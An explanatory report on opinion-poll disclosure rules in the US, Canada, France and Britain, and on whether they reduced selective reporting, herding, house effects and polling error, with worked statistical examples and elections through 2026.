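American politicians have threatened to make disclosure a legal duty. In 1968 Representative Lucien Nedzi proposed fining pollsters up to $1,000 or jailing them for up to 90 days if they failed to reveal their sponsors and basic methods. Congress never passed the bill. According to Weldon, Nedzi suggested that the prospect of a law might work as well as passing one.

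The *Canada Elections Act* (2000) requires disclosure for polls published during an election campaign. Whoever first publishes the results, and anyone who repeats them within 24 hours, must state the sponsor, the firm, the dates, the population, the number of people contacted and, where applicable, the margin of error. Except in broadcasts, they must also give the question wording.

The sponsor has to publish a fuller report covering the sampling method, the numbers of people who took part and who refused, the treatment of undecided people, and the weights. As late as the 2015 election, the sponsor only had to provide this report on request, according to an official reminder to the media (Marketwired, 2015). The report must now be online, and its address must appear alongside the results. Canadian law thus requires pollsters to publish the response figures that are available only on request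 under AAPOR's code.

*The 2000 Canadian Election and Poll Reporting under the New Elections Act* (Durand, 2002) found that newspapers generally printed the basic facts about polls and the question wording. The fuller reports rarely included response rates, refusal rates or the sampling method. Nobody seemed to be checking. Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, waited for the public to complain, and the media relied on the pollsters.

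De Clercy and Ferguson (2003) compared coverage of the last two elections and defended the law in *The 2000 Election and the New Elections Act Poll Reporting Provisions*. Durand objected in her reply, *The New Act Has Merit if Enforced Exactly What I Said*, that they had studied a single newspaper, while her study covered first-hand reports of national polls across the Canadian press. Both sides agreed that the main weakness was enforcement.

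Durand repeated the exercise for the 2004 election in Elections Canada's *Perspectives électorales* (2005). She examined 24 articles that were the first to present a national poll. Most gave the basic facts, but only one told readers how to get the fuller report. She then looked for the fuller details on the six polling firms' websites and found a response rate for one poll out of 22.

The details that were published could also mislead readers. Eighteen of the 24 articles discussed voting intentions by region, nearly always without the regional sample sizes or margins of error. Most outlets also quoted the margin of error for everyone interviewed, although between 7% and 26% of those people had not said how they would vote. In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin widens from ±3.1 to ±3.6 points if 26% don't say how they would vote.

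In *Regulatory Compliance in Opinion Poll Reporting During the 2004 Canadian Election*, Ferguson and De Clercy (2005) examined 18 newspapers' coverage of the same campaign and reached a harsher conclusion, that compliance was low. The two studies probably differ because Durand counted only first reports in national outlets, which tend to be the most thorough. Ferguson and De Clercy still wanted to keep the law, but they wanted it enforced.

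The evidence that is hardest for the law's supporters to explain comes from *The Regulation of Poll Reporting in Canada* (Gosselin and Pétry, 2009). The law covers election polls and leaves the media to decide what to report about all others, so Gosselin and Pétry could compare the two. In *La Presse*, the *Globe and Mail* and the *Calgary Herald*, stories about unregulated polls contained at least as much technical information as stories about regulated ones. The amount of information depended on the kind of article. Long pieces about a poll the newspaper had paid for gave far more detail than short ones that mentioned somebody else's poll in passing.

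Gosselin and Pétry took this to mean that rules hardly affect newsroom routines. But journalists who had learned to list the details for election polls may have carried on doing so for other polls, and comparing the two kinds of poll can't rule that out. The comparison does suggest that requiring the media to list these details will fail in short news items, where space is scarce, and that it is better to require whoever commissioned the poll to publish a full report.

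The Commissioner of Canada Elections can now investigate breaches, prosecute them, or issue penalties of up to $1,500 for an individual and $5,000 for a company, with each further day counting as a separate violation, according to the Government of Canada. These studies predate the current penalties and the online report, so they describe a weaker law than the one in force.

### A regulator that checks every poll in France

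France has gone further by setting up a regulator, the Commission des sondages, that examines polls without waiting for a complaint. French polling law requires pollsters to publish margins of error and send the commission a technical notice that anyone may consult. The commission's *Rapport d'activité 2022* (2022) describes systematic checks of how every poll within its remit was published and whether it was reliable, and a nearly complete review of how firms managed their panels.

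In 2025, the commission's leaders told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that two experts check the polls, one from the national statistics institute and one trained as a statistician. They judge quality as well as disclosure, whereas AAPOR and the British Polling Council decline to judge quality. Some of the commission's first public corrections, in the early 1980s, concerned polls of only 200 people.

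A regulator that checks everything it receives still can't check data that pollsters don't send. The 2025 inquiry discussed a published table estimating how voters would switch between candidates in a second round. The commission wrote in an internal note that it lacked the raw data to verify the estimates. According to the Assemblée nationale, the pollsters replied that they had asked a real question about the second round, but that the commission only wanted notices for questions whose results they published directly. They had published only the table derived from the answers, so they had not sent the data.

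The requirement to publish a margin of error is a problem in France because most firms there use quota samples, for which the usual formula has no strict justification. The Assemblée nationale inquiry asked pollsters whether their margins applied. AAPOR's rule gives readers a better warning because it requires a firm to explain the model behind such a figure or state that it has none.

French pollsters probably disclose more completely to their regulator than Canadian pollsters did to the public in the early years of Canada's system, because someone routinely reads the filings. But the evidence for this comes mainly from the regulator's own account of its work. Canada's record is better documented because independent researchers counted the disclosures in newspapers.

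### Archives, journals and newsrooms

Journals and funders can also make disclosure a condition of publishing or funding academic pollsters' work. AAPOR's journals ask for the details listed in its code, and the *American Journal of Political Science* began requiring authors to share their data in 2012, a year after the US National Science Foundation made data sharing a condition of its large grants. These conditions have little influence on commercial firms that never submit papers.

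Commercial firms need press coverage, and the Associated Press stylebook, as reproduced by the American Press Institute, tells journalists not to report a poll if the pollster or sponsor refuses to provide the information needed to judge it. Such a refusal is a useful warning, and pollster ratings that reward openness rest on similar reasoning. Kathleen Weldon, who directs data operations at the Roper Center, a polling archive at Cornell University, told The Journalist's Resource in *3 takeaways from 2 webinars to help you cover opinion polling* (2026) that good polls are almost always transparent, though bad ones can be too.

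A newsroom's refusal to report a poll matters less when the pollster can reach the public directly. By 2005, some of the new online and automated-call firms were publishing results on their own websites and getting wide attention without passing the checks that major outlets applied. Most of the pollsters in the 2014 audit did not disclose every item on AAPOR's list, and they continued to publish polls.

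The Roper Center has a different kind of leverage, because it decides which polls enter the world's largest archive of opinion data. It has long required basic disclosure from depositors. Until 2018 it also avoided online volunteer samples and automated calls. That year its board agreed to admit polls using these newer methods to a separate collection if the firm supplies the full dataset and a longer list of "core" details. The board also approved a transparency score beside every new dataset in the catalogue, so that users can compare how open polls are.

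However, the core details remain optional for polls using traditional methods. The archive depends on firms that donate their data, and according to Weldon, it feared that long-standing donors would stop if it suddenly required more of them.

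## Did the codes reduce selective reporting of polls?

A pollster could disclose every item on AAPOR's list and still mislead the public by choosing what to release. A firm or its client can withhold a whole poll. The firm can weight the same interviews in several ways and publish the version it likes best. It can also herd, which means adjusting or withholding results to stay close to what other firms have already published.

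### What the rules cover

The codes do little about withheld polls. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, a page of rules and answers to common questions, confirms that the duty to disclose applies only to released results. Nobody has to tell the public that a private poll took place, and pollsters may even have to keep it secret. AAPOR requires members to keep a client's findings confidential unless the client authorises their release, so a pollster who revealed that a campaign had commissioned five polls and published one would probably be breaking the code.

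Firms can also withhold the answers to some of a poll's questions. If they plan to do so, AAPOR advises them to ask those questions last. This keeps the withheld questions from influencing the published answers, but it also reduces what the firm has to reveal.

The code bars members from "knowingly" selecting methods that yield misleading conclusions, but it doesn't require them to say how many weightings they tried. AAPOR's guidance also allows general descriptions of proprietary methods, so a firm can describe its formula for likely voters as "based on several questions about voting intention and past voting". An outsider who can't see the formula can't tell whether the firm adjusted it after looking at the results.

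AAPOR has no specific rule on herding. Its ban on knowingly misleading methods would cover herding done in bad faith, but an analyst who prefers the weights that move a strange result closer to other polls may sincerely believe they are better.

British rules are stricter. Under the British Polling Council's *Objects And Rules*, a firm must report any change since its last poll in how it estimates voting intention. If a client publishes part of a private poll, the firm has two working days to publish other findings on the same topic, and it must also release any that cast doubt on the published ones. The council applied an earlier version of this rule when The Guardian printed some details of a private poll of four Liberal Democrat seats. Its *Statement concerning private polls* explained that findings are no longer protected once the organisation that commissioned them makes them public.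 But the rule appears to cover only other findings from the same survey, so a party that commissions five separate polls could still publish one and keep four private.

### How to test for herding

Outsiders can't examine unpublished polls, but they can check whether the published ones agree too closely. Chance would make results differ even if every firm used identical methods. The formula that helped expose Research 2000 gives the expected variance of a candidate's lead when the two candidates' percentages replace the favourable and unfavourable ratings.

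Suppose a race is tied at 48% each and ten firms each interview 1,000 people. The formula gives a variance of 9.6. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 3.1 points and measures how far results typically fall from their average. About three of the ten polls should therefore show one candidate ahead by more than 3.1 points. Now suppose the ten published leads are +1, 0, −1, +2, 0, +1, −1, 0, −2 and +1. Their average is 0.1, and their squared distances from that average add up to 12.9. Dividing 12.9 by the expected variance of 9.6 gives 1.3. Random sampling would give about 9 on average (the number of polls minus one), and a figure as low as 1.3 only about once in 500 sets of ten polls.

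Something other than luck has made these polls agree, but it need not be herding. Weighting by past vote could do it. Imagine that everyone supports one of two parties, the last election was a tie, and 95% of each party's voters have stayed loyal. An unweighted sample of 1,000 will often contain too many former voters of one party and so show a false lead. A firm that weights by past vote corrects that accident, and the only remaining uncertainty is how many people have switched. The standard deviation of the lead falls from 3.2 points to 1.4. (This assumes that people report their past vote correctly, and it ignores the precision lost to unequal weights.)

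Other features of real polls increase the spread. Weighting by variables unrelated to the vote makes results less precise, and house effects keep firms' results apart. A set of polls could therefore have about the spread that the formula predicts even if some firms were herding.

### The British polls of 2015

The final polls before the British general election of 7 May 2015 put the Conservatives and Labour level, at 34% each on average. The Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. In *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) mainly blamed samples with too many Labour supporters. They also examined why the pollsters had agreed so closely on the wrong answer. Only 19 of the 91 campaign polls had shown the parties more than two points apart.

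Survation had a poll that got the result right but didn't publish it. The firm interviewed 1,045 people by telephone the day before the election and found the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%. It had told the *Daily Mirror* about the poll as something it might share. Survation's chief executive, Lyons Lowe (2015), explained the decision the morning after the vote in a statement titled *snatching defeat from jaws of victory*. He admitted that the figures seemed so "out of line" with all the other polls, including Survation's own, that he "chickened out".

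If the parties had been tied at 34%, a random sample of that size would have shown either side leading by six points or more only about one time in 50. The poll was therefore decent evidence that the consensus was wrong. But a firm may be more likely to lose clients if it alone is wrong than if all its rivals are wrong too. Lyons Lowe broke no disclosure rule by withholding the poll, because it had not been made public. He released the full tables with his statement and offered the raw data to anyone who asked.

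The public knows about this poll because it turned out to be right, and Lyons Lowe would have had little reason to mention it if the election had been a tie. Famous examples of withheld polls are therefore a poor guide to how accurate withheld polls usually are, or how many exist. The New Statesman's *Britain in numbers*, which argues that firms should publish their outliers, also describes one that was wrong. Redfield and Wilton published a poll showing a sharp shift against Labour just after local elections in which people had voted quite differently. The firm's next few surveys showed that the result was a fluke, and little harm came of it.

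Sturgis and colleagues tested for herding by using the spread of polls early in the campaign as a baseline and allowing for the larger samples in the final polls. They did not rely on the simple formula. Matt Singh had earlier used that formula and found no evidence of herding, but British firms weight by past vote or party identification, which can make honest results vary less than the formula predicts. Measured against the early polls, the variance of the Conservative lead had halved by the day before the election. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), meaning that chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time if nothing had really changed. Sturgis and colleagues thought the lack of significance was probably due to the small number of polls.

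All nine of the council's members that had polled the election gave the inquiry their raw data, so it could rerun their calculations. Five firms had changed their methods during the campaign. When the inquiry applied each firm's earlier method to its final interviews, the spread grew by less than 10%. It would have had to double to return to its early-campaign level, so the changes of method explained little of the convergence.

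The inquiry then weighted every firm's final poll in the same way, by sex, age, region and vote in 2010. The reweighted results differed more than the published ones, ranging from a Labour lead of four points to a Conservative lead of two. One would expect this if each firm had tuned its weights until its result looked plausible. However, a firm may also choose unusual weights because they suit its sample, and most of the weighting procedures dated from before the campaign.

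The polls converged only on the lead, not on each party's share of the vote. This could still reflect herding because, as the inquiry pointed out, the lead makes headlines. A pollster might hesitate over a weighting that put one party well ahead, but not care whether the result was 33–33 or 35–35.

Sturgis and colleagues concluded that herding may have contributed to the consensus. They thought collusion unlikely and suspected that each firm was trying to be accurate. They could not determine the cause because the raw data behind a published poll doesn't record why an analyst preferred one weighting to another.

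They proposed registering polls before fieldwork. Each entry would list the intended sample size, dates, quotas and weighting targets, so anyone could later check whether a firm had withheld a poll, changed its weights, or kept interviewing because it disliked the early results.

In March 2016 the British Polling Council immediately adopted three other recommendations, which required members to explain their weights more fully, report changes of method since their last poll, and give raw data to any inquiry the council set up. It promised only to consider how to respond to the recommendation on registration. *Improving election polling methodologies*, a London School of Economics case study of the inquiry's influence, reports that the council postponed its answer. The current rules do not require registration, so a firm in Survation's position could still withhold the same poll without breaking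 them.

### The American polls of 2024

American polls agreed unusually closely in 2024, and observers again suspected herding. AAPOR set up a task force to review the year's polling. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, measured how far swing-state presidential polls fell from their state's average in the last two weeks before the election. The standard deviation of the lead was 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. By the simple formula for sampling error, polls of a tied race would vary this little only if each interviewed about 1,800 people, more than most state polls do.

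The task force's main test relied on timing, because a firm can copy only polls that already exist. A herding firm's results should therefore be closer to the polls released before its own than to those released afterwards. For each poll, the task force calculated its distance from the average of other polls in the previous seven days and from the average in the following seven. Overall, the two distances did not differ significantly. Only one firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls, which could easily happen by chance when a test covers many firms. Controlling for house effects did not change the findings.

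This test works best when public opinion is moving. If the average stays near a tie for weeks, a firm that copies it will publish results as close to later polls as to earlier ones. The test would therefore have trouble detecting a general drift towards a tie, which the British inquiry considered the one kind of herding that could explain both the polls' agreement and their error in 2015.

The task force's reweighting experiment is more persuasive. Twenty-four pollsters shared individual-level data, and the task force applied the same weights to all of it. Among the samples that recorded how people had voted in 2020, the errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points before weighting, 5.2 after weighting by demographics alone, and 4.8 with the firms' own weights. In a slightly different set of samples, weighting by both demographics and 2020 vote gave 4.1. (These figures are larger than the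 2.3 for swing states partly because they cover many kinds of contest.)

Uniform weights thus left the American polls at least as close together as the firms' own weights did, whereas in Britain they had increased the spread. They should have increased it in America too if firms there had been tuning their weights to match one another. The task force concluded that more firms were using similar political information, such as party and past vote, to choose and weight their samples. That is probably the best explanation, although demographic weights accounted for much of the agreement in this experiment.

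However, the task force had asked 86 organisations for data, and a firm that had tampered with its weights would be among the least likely to share its data. The experiment also can't detect polls that nobody released.

If most firms weight their polls using the same wrong assumption about who will vote, their polls will miss in the same direction, and readers may mistake the agreement for certainty. The 2024 polls were more accurate than those of 2020, but on average they still underestimated Republicans.

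### Polls from partisan sponsors

Campaigns and their allies have a reason to publish only favorable polls. The Bulwark's *The (Nonpartisan) Polls Were Fine, Actually* estimated that polls by Republican firms overstated their party's strength in the 2022 midterms by roughly three points more than nonpartisan polls did.

Selective release could account for a gap of that size, since publishing only a candidate's best of three or four polls of 1,000 people in a tied race gives that candidate an apparent lead of about three points on average. But bad methods could have the same effect, and The Bulwark mostly blamed those. It likened the polling firm Trafalgar Group's approach to artificially adding Republicans to its samples. Published polls alone can't show how much of the three points came from each cause, because that would require a count of the polls that stayed private.

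Selective release can improve a firm's accuracy record. In 2024, Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others. Pasek and colleagues suggested that this may be because those firms tend to release Republican-friendly numbers, which helps only in years when the average poll overestimates Democratic support. They found no such advantage in a similar analysis of 2022. A reader who judged firms by their accuracy in 2024 might therefore reward a practice that made them misleading in 2022.

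AAPOR's rule on naming the sponsor gives readers some protection, because they can discount a poll paid for by a campaign, though they have to guess by how much.

### The missing evidence

No before-and-after or cross-country study appears to have found that a disclosure code reduced any of these practices. The timing of the known cases is also discouraging. Sturgis and colleagues cite three analyses from 2012 to 2014 that found signs of herding in American polls, more than 25 years after AAPOR's list became compulsory. Survation withheld its poll a decade after the British Polling Council began. Nobody has measured whether selective reporting would have been worse without the codes.

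Britain's reforms may have reduced selective reporting indirectly. The director of the polling firm Deltapoll, quoted in the London School of Economics' case study, thought that journalists had begun to focus more on trends and less on individual polls, so that outliers "probably get less recognition than they used to". If so, publishing an outlier has become less embarrassing, and firms have less reason to withhold one. The case study does not include figures on withheld polls, which would be needed to test this.

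A convincing study would start with a register like the one the British inquiry proposed. An independent archive could log every voting-intention poll before the interviews began and keep the entries sealed until after the election to protect clients. Researchers could use the log from a first election to measure how much firms withheld under the existing rules. Before the next election, the archive could pick half the firms at random and tell them it would later publish their entries. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of publicity from everything else that changed between the elections. Researchers could count the polls that were never published, check whether their results differed from those of the published polls, and record how often firms departed from their planned weights.

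The sealed log might itself make firms behave better, in which case the study would understate the effect of a register. Firms that often withhold polls would be unlikely to volunteer, so a body such as the British Polling Council would have to require its members to take part.

One national election produces far too few final polls to measure a change in herding. In a simple comparison of two periods, researchers would need about 50 independent polls in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the variance. They would have to combine polls from many contests and use a better baseline for chance variation than the simple formula. Members of the British inquiry have since proposed one, according to the London School of Economics. Their method draws repeated samples from a poll's own interviews to estimate how much its result would vary by chance. This requires individual respondents'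 answers, which most firms still don't publish.

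## Did disclosure reduce house effects or polling error?

A polling firm can publish every poll it conducts, describe each one fully, and still be wrong in the same direction every time. Disclosure codes don't prohibit this, but they might discourage it, because readers and rivals who can see a firm's methods can criticise them, and the firm may respond by improving them. To find out whether this has happened, an analyst has to separate a firm's consistent error from chance and from errors shared by the whole industry.

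### The house-effect model

Political scientists commonly treat a poll result as a sum:

$$\text{poll result} = \text{true opinion} + \text{house effect} + \text{sampling noise}$$

True opinion can change from day to day. A firm's house effect stays the same as long as the firm keeps its methods. Sampling noise differs in every poll and averages to zero over many polls.

Suppose firms A, B and C each poll 1,000 people ten times in a race where opinion isn't moving. On average, A's polls put the Democrat 6 points ahead, B's put the Democrat 3 points ahead, and C's show a tie. The standard deviation of the lead due to chance is about 3.1 points in a single poll and about 1 point in an average of ten. The 6-point gap between A and C is far too large to be chance, so their methods must be producing different answers.

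The polls can't show which firm is right. If the Democrat truly leads by 3 points, the house effects are +3, 0 and −3, and B is accurate. If the Republican leads by 1 point, the house effects are +7, +4 and +1, and C is nearly accurate. All thirty polls fit both cases equally well. An analyst who averages them will report a Democratic lead of 3 points with a margin of error of ±1.1, which seems to rule out a Republican lead even though the polls contain no evidence against one.

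Averaging removes house effects only if they cancel out. An error that every firm makes remains however many polls go into the average, just as averaging several laboratories' scores would not correct for mistakes in an answer key they all used. Analysts can therefore measure how far each firm is from the others before an election, but they can't measure how far the firms are from the truth until they have the result.

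Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* used the result of the 2004 Australian federal election to estimate how far each polling firm had been from true voter support. Five firms published 66 polls between mid-June and the vote in October. With minor-party voters allocated to one of the two main sides, their estimates of support for the governing Coalition ran from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the actual results of 22 elections between 1949 and 2001. Jackman's model allowed true support to change slightly each day but fixed its final value at the Coalition's actual 52.7%.

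| Firm | Interviews | House effect on Coalition share (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Online volunteers | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |
| Roy Morgan | Almost all face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 |
| Galaxy | Telephone | 0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 |
| Average of the five | | −2.8 | −4.3 to −1.2 |

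In a version of the paper written before the vote, Jackman assumed that the five house effects would average zero. They actually averaged −2.8, so a simple average of the firms' polls would have shown a near tie in an election that the Coalition won by more than five points.

Jackman needed only each poll's result, dates and sample size to measure the house effects, but explaining the effects was harder. The telephone polls did best, but the online poll also relied on volunteers, so the comparison couldn't show whether polling online or using volunteers caused the error. Some of the error came from how firms allocated minor-party voters. Newspoll and Morgan were further off on the two-party figure than on first preferences, whereas Galaxy, which allocated these voters as they had split in 2001, was accurate on both. Jackman also had to ask every firm whether it had changed its methods during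 the campaign, because the model assumes that it had not. Under a British Polling Council rule, firms must now report changes of method, so British readers don't have to ask.

Shared errors are common in American election polls too. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections from 1998 to 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied. Polls of the same race tended to err in the same direction, by an average of 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Errors in the lead are twice as large. If each of twenty Senate polls has a chance error of 2 points, averaging them cuts the chance error to less than half a point but does not reduce the shared error of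 2.1 points.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polling firms share errors because they struggle to reach the same people and make similar guesses about who will vote. This shared error showed no consistent trend over the period. AAPOR's disclosure list was nominally compulsory throughout, so it evidently didn't produce a steady improvement. But response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, and polls might have become worse without the list. The data also end in the year the Transparency Initiative opened, too early to test its effect.

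### Five answers from the same interviews

In September 2016 the *New York Times* gave four outside teams the raw data from its poll of 867 Florida voters and asked each to estimate the state of the presidential race. According to *Trump +1 in Florida* (Gelman, 2016), three of the teams put Hillary Clinton ahead, by 4, 3 and 1 points. The newspaper's own pollster, Siena College, also had Clinton ahead by 1. The fourth team, which included the statistician Andrew Gelman, had Donald Trump ahead by 1.

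Everyone used the same interviews, so this five-point range came from decisions about weighting and about who was likely to vote, not from sampling noise or question wording. Gelman's team differed from the others mainly because it weighted by party registration, and the sample contained more registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters. A firm that always weighted this way would have a different house effect from one that never did.

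Gelman thought the disagreement was smaller than it looked. The five estimates of the lead had a standard deviation of about 2 points, or 1 point on each candidate's share. For a sample of 867, chance alone gives the lead a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. However, if a firm averaged ten such polls, the chance error would fall to about 1 point, while a 2-point difference caused by its usual methods would remain.

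The *Times* also published some demographic details of the electorate that each estimate assumed. Gelman welcomed this because readers could judge those assumptions as well as the headline figures. A reader who knows that party registration caused much of the gap can check how many registered Democrats usually vote in Florida, but publishing the details did not bring the five estimates closer together.

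### Are open firms more accurate?

The best-known evidence that openness and accuracy go together comes from pollster ratings. *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024) explains a new version of the ratings published by 538, the polling site formerly called FiveThirtyEight. The site gave each poll up to ten points for disclosures such as exact question wording and the sample sizes of key subgroups. It then combined a firm's average with its membership of the Transparency Initiative, or its sharing of data with the Roper Center, into a transparency score. That score and the firm's accuracy record determined its star rating. The site used openness partly as a substitute for a track record, which many firms lack.

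538 compared polling firms that belonged to the Transparency Initiative or shared data with Roper with firms that did neither. The firms that did at least one were more accurate by over 3.5 points in 2000 and by about 1.8 points in 2022.

The gap in 2000 can't be an effect of the initiative, which opened in 2014. 538 classified firms by what they were doing in December 2023 and applied that label to their earlier polls. Sharing data with Roper could have had some influence by 2000, since Roper was already collecting it, but the label doesn't show which firms were sharing then. The label also favours the more open group, because firms had to last until 2023 to be in it. A firm that polled badly in 2000 and closed in 2005 could never join the initiative, so it counts against the less open group.

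The accuracy gap between members and other firms was about half as large in 2022 as in 2000. If joining the initiative had made firms more accurate, one might expect the gap to have grown after 2014. But this isn't good evidence that the initiative failed, because the worst firms may have closed, other firms may have copied the members' methods, and the label's bias in favor of surviving firms shrinks as the elections get closer to 2023.

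The article also cited work by Mark Blumenthal, who helped design the score. It first reported he had found that more open firms were more accurate in the long run, but a correction the same day limited the finding to the 2022 elections.

Readers can still use this pattern to choose between two unfamiliar polls. The firm that publishes its methods is probably the better one to trust, even if openness is only a sign of competence. But 538's comparison can't show whether disclosing makes a firm better, which an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to require disclosure.

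Pollsters had argued over the same problem in 2010, when Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight published the ratings that led Daily Kos to drop Research 2000. Silver gave a "transparency bonus" to firms that belonged to the National Council on Public Polls or had pledged to support AAPOR's planned initiative by 1 June. Patrick Murray, director of the Monmouth University Polling Institute, reanalysed the ratings in *Are Nate Silver's Pollster Ratings "Done Right"* (2010). He pointed out that the deadline was arbitrary because AAPOR didn't issue a general call for support until 7 June. The firms that met it had either helped to plan the initiative or happened to attend AAPOR's conference in May. Pledging also could not have improved the polls being rated, which the firms had already conducted.

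Murray then split the firms by how many polls they had in the database. A lower score means a smaller error.

| Firms | Average score, "transparent" firms | Average score, other firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 262 | −0.63 (27 firms) | +0.68 (235 firms) | 1.31 |
| At least ten polls | −0.32 (19 firms) | +0.03 (44 firms) | 0.35 |
| Fewer than ten polls | −1.38 (8 firms) | +0.83 (191 firms) | 2.21 |

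Among firms with at least ten polls, the gap shrank to 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.29, so there may have been no real difference. Murray suspected that the bonus mostly rewarded experience. About 70% of the "transparent" firms had at least ten polls, compared with 19% of the others, and firms with only a few polls tend to have larger errors.

These figures only partly support that explanation. If experience accounted for the whole gap, the gap should also have shrunk among the less experienced firms, but there it grew. However, that larger gap depends on eight "transparent" firms, and none of Murray's tests at different levels of output found a statistically significant difference. The safest reading is that readers could learn little from openness about firms with a long record. They may have learned more from it about the others, but the evidence was too weak to support a large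 bonus.

A better test would follow the same firms over time. Organisations have joined the Transparency Initiative in different years since 2014, so a researcher could compare the change in each firm's error after it joined with the change over the same elections at similar firms that had not yet joined. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

### The 2024 polls

In AAPOR's review of the 2024 elections, Pasek and colleagues looked for links between accuracy and particular methods. They collected 611 poll results from the final two weeks before the election, drawn from 403 surveys, since one survey can cover several races. On average, the results missed the final margin between the two main candidates by 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020. State-level presidential polls were more accurate than in any presidential election since 1944.

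Most of the remaining error was shared across polls. When the task force let misses in opposite directions cancel out, the average error was still 2.7 points towards the Democrats. That figure would have equalled the average size of the misses if every poll had leaned that way.

Few methods made much difference. Polls that drew their samples from lists of registered voters sometimes did slightly worse than polls using volunteer panels or lists of addresses. Polls that weighted by party identification did slightly better. The pattern was clearer for likely-voter models, which pollsters use to predict which respondents will vote. Firms whose models used voting records or several characteristics of each person did better than firms that only asked people whether they would vote. Even that advantage was modest, and firms that used one of these methods often used others too, so the task force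 couldn't isolate the effect of any single choice.

Incomplete disclosure made the analysis harder. Many releases left out the sampling frame, the weighting variables or the likely-voter model. Only 39 of the 86 organisations the task force approached completed its questionnaire about methods. Disclosure might improve polling slowly and indirectly, by letting researchers learn which methods work, but the gaps in 2024 limited what they could learn.

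The house-effect model helps explain why Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024 but not in 2022. A firm whose results were always 2 points more Republican than the average poll would have missed by only 0.7 points in 2024, when the average overstated the Democrats by 2.7. The same firm would have missed by 2.6 points in 2022, when the average overstated the Republicans by 0.6, even if its methods and openness had not changed.

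Polls with similar headline figures also disagreed widely about how particular groups would vote. Some national surveys had Kamala Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, while others had her losing them. Estimates for young adults, white graduates and independents differed by 15 to 20 points between firms. Such differences can cancel out in the total. If Hispanic voters make up a tenth of the electorate, a 25-point difference among them changes the headline lead by 2.5 points, and an opposite 2.8-point difference among everybody else offsets it.

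Chance must explain much of this, since the lead in a subgroup of 100 people has a margin of error of about ±19 points. But Pasek and colleagues concluded that chance didn't explain all of it, because firms also differed in their questions, sampling frames, weights and definitions of the groups. The subgroups still varied substantially after the researchers reweighted the samples to match the election results. Weighting by past vote can bring firms' headline figures closer together even if the firms still disagree about the electorate. Readers can discover such disagreements only when firms publish results by subgroup, which AAPOR's code doesn't require.

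### Accuracy as the only standard

In July 2025 Big Data Poll, InsiderAdvantage, Trafalgar Group and Rasmussen Reports formed the National Association of Independent Pollsters, which presented itself as a rival to AAPOR. According to the Washington Examiner (2025), all four firms had been among the ten most accurate pollsters of the 2024 election, and the group would invite new members based on their accuracy records. Its chairman, Richard Baris, said that members had already proved their accuracy, so "we don't need to set any standards."

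The founders' spokesman, Robert Cahaly of Trafalgar, complained that other firms often hid how they conducted their surveys. But the association did not make disclosure a condition of membership. One might ask why anybody needs to inspect a firm's methods if its results are consistently right.

A polling firm's accuracy in one election is weak evidence that it will be accurate in the next. Nearly all polls in 2024 erred towards the Democrats, and Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* noted that firms with Republican-leaning house effects did better as a result. It advised readers not to give much weight to a firm's performance in a single cycle. Accuracy records are also of little help with questions that no election settles, such as how many people think AI is developing too fast.

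In November 2026 the shared error went the other way. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculated that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss in either direction of 2.8 points since 1998. Democrats did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, reported that the average had the wrong candidate ahead in a few contests, including the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race. The imaginary firm that leaned 2 points more Republican than the average, and missed by 0.7 points in 2024, would have missed by 5.5 points in 2026.

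InsiderAdvantage, one of the association's founders, had roughly that experience. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five national firms by their final polls in six close Senate races. InsiderAdvantage came fourth, with an average error of 4.88 points over the four races it polled. The *New York Times*/Siena poll came first, with 2.10. Two of InsiderAdvantage's polls dated from mid or late October, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In the two races it polled in the last week, Ohio and Alaska, its average error was 3.65 points, against 1.75 for *Times*/Siena.

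A handful of races can't show that more transparent pollsters are more accurate. In January 2024, 538 rated *Times*/Siena the country's most accurate pollster and gave it top marks for accuracy and transparency combined, yet it was not near the top of Silver Bulletin's list for that year. AtlasIntel was near the top in 2024 and came second in the 2026 Senate ranking, with an average error of 2.42 points. A long accuracy record is useful evidence about a firm, but readers need to know the direction of its errors as well as their size, because a firm that leans one way will look skilful whenever the rest of the industry leans the other.

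### Errors that readers could see

The close agreement among swing-state polls in 2024 suggests that house effects may have shrunk as more firms used the same political information. Nearly 70% of national polls that year weighted by party or past vote, according to a Pew analysis cited in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, Axios, 2026). Disclosure could have contributed by making successful methods easier to copy, though no study has tested that.

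Closer agreement isn't always an improvement, because firms that share a method also share its faults. Before the 2026 vote, Nuttycombe and Foley warned of one such fault in *Total Recall Bias*. They argued that some people who had voted for Trump in 2024 no longer admitted it, so weighting by recalled vote would give too much influence to the Trump voters who did. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024. Two of the Trump voters have since switched to the Democrats and now tell pollsters that they voted for Harris. Everyone else has stayed loyal, so the Democrats lead by 52 to 48. The pollster sees 52 people who say they voted for Harris, concludes that the sample has too many Harris voters, and weights both groups to 50, so the poll shows a tie.

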